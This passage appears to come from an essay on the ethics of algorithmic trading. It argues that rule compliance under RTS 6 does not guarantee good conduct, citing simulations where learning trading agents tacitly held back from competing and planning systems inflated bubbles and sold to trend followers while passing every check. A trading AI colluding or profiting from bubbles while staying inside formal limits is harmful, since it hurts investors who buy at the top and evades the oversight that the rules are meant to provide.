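A trading system can comply with every rule and still cause harm that no rule clearly covers. In Dou and colleagues' simulated market, speculators learned to hold back from competing. They never placed a misleading order, and they would have passed all five checks in RTS 6.

A system complies if its orders stay within known rules. One can call that ethical in Floridi's sense, with the rules as the threshold, but it gives no reason to expect good conduct in situations the rules don't cover. A firm's compliance can be part of acting ethically, depending on how the firm uses what it learns. Suppose the firm finds in testing that a policy creates bubbles and sells to trend followers, as the planning systems did in simulation. Its lawyers think this is probably legal, and the policy has not triggered any of the limits. If the firm leaves the policy running because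 the yearly review does not cover bubbles, it may have complied with every article of RTS 6, but the people who bought at the top would still have good reason to complain.
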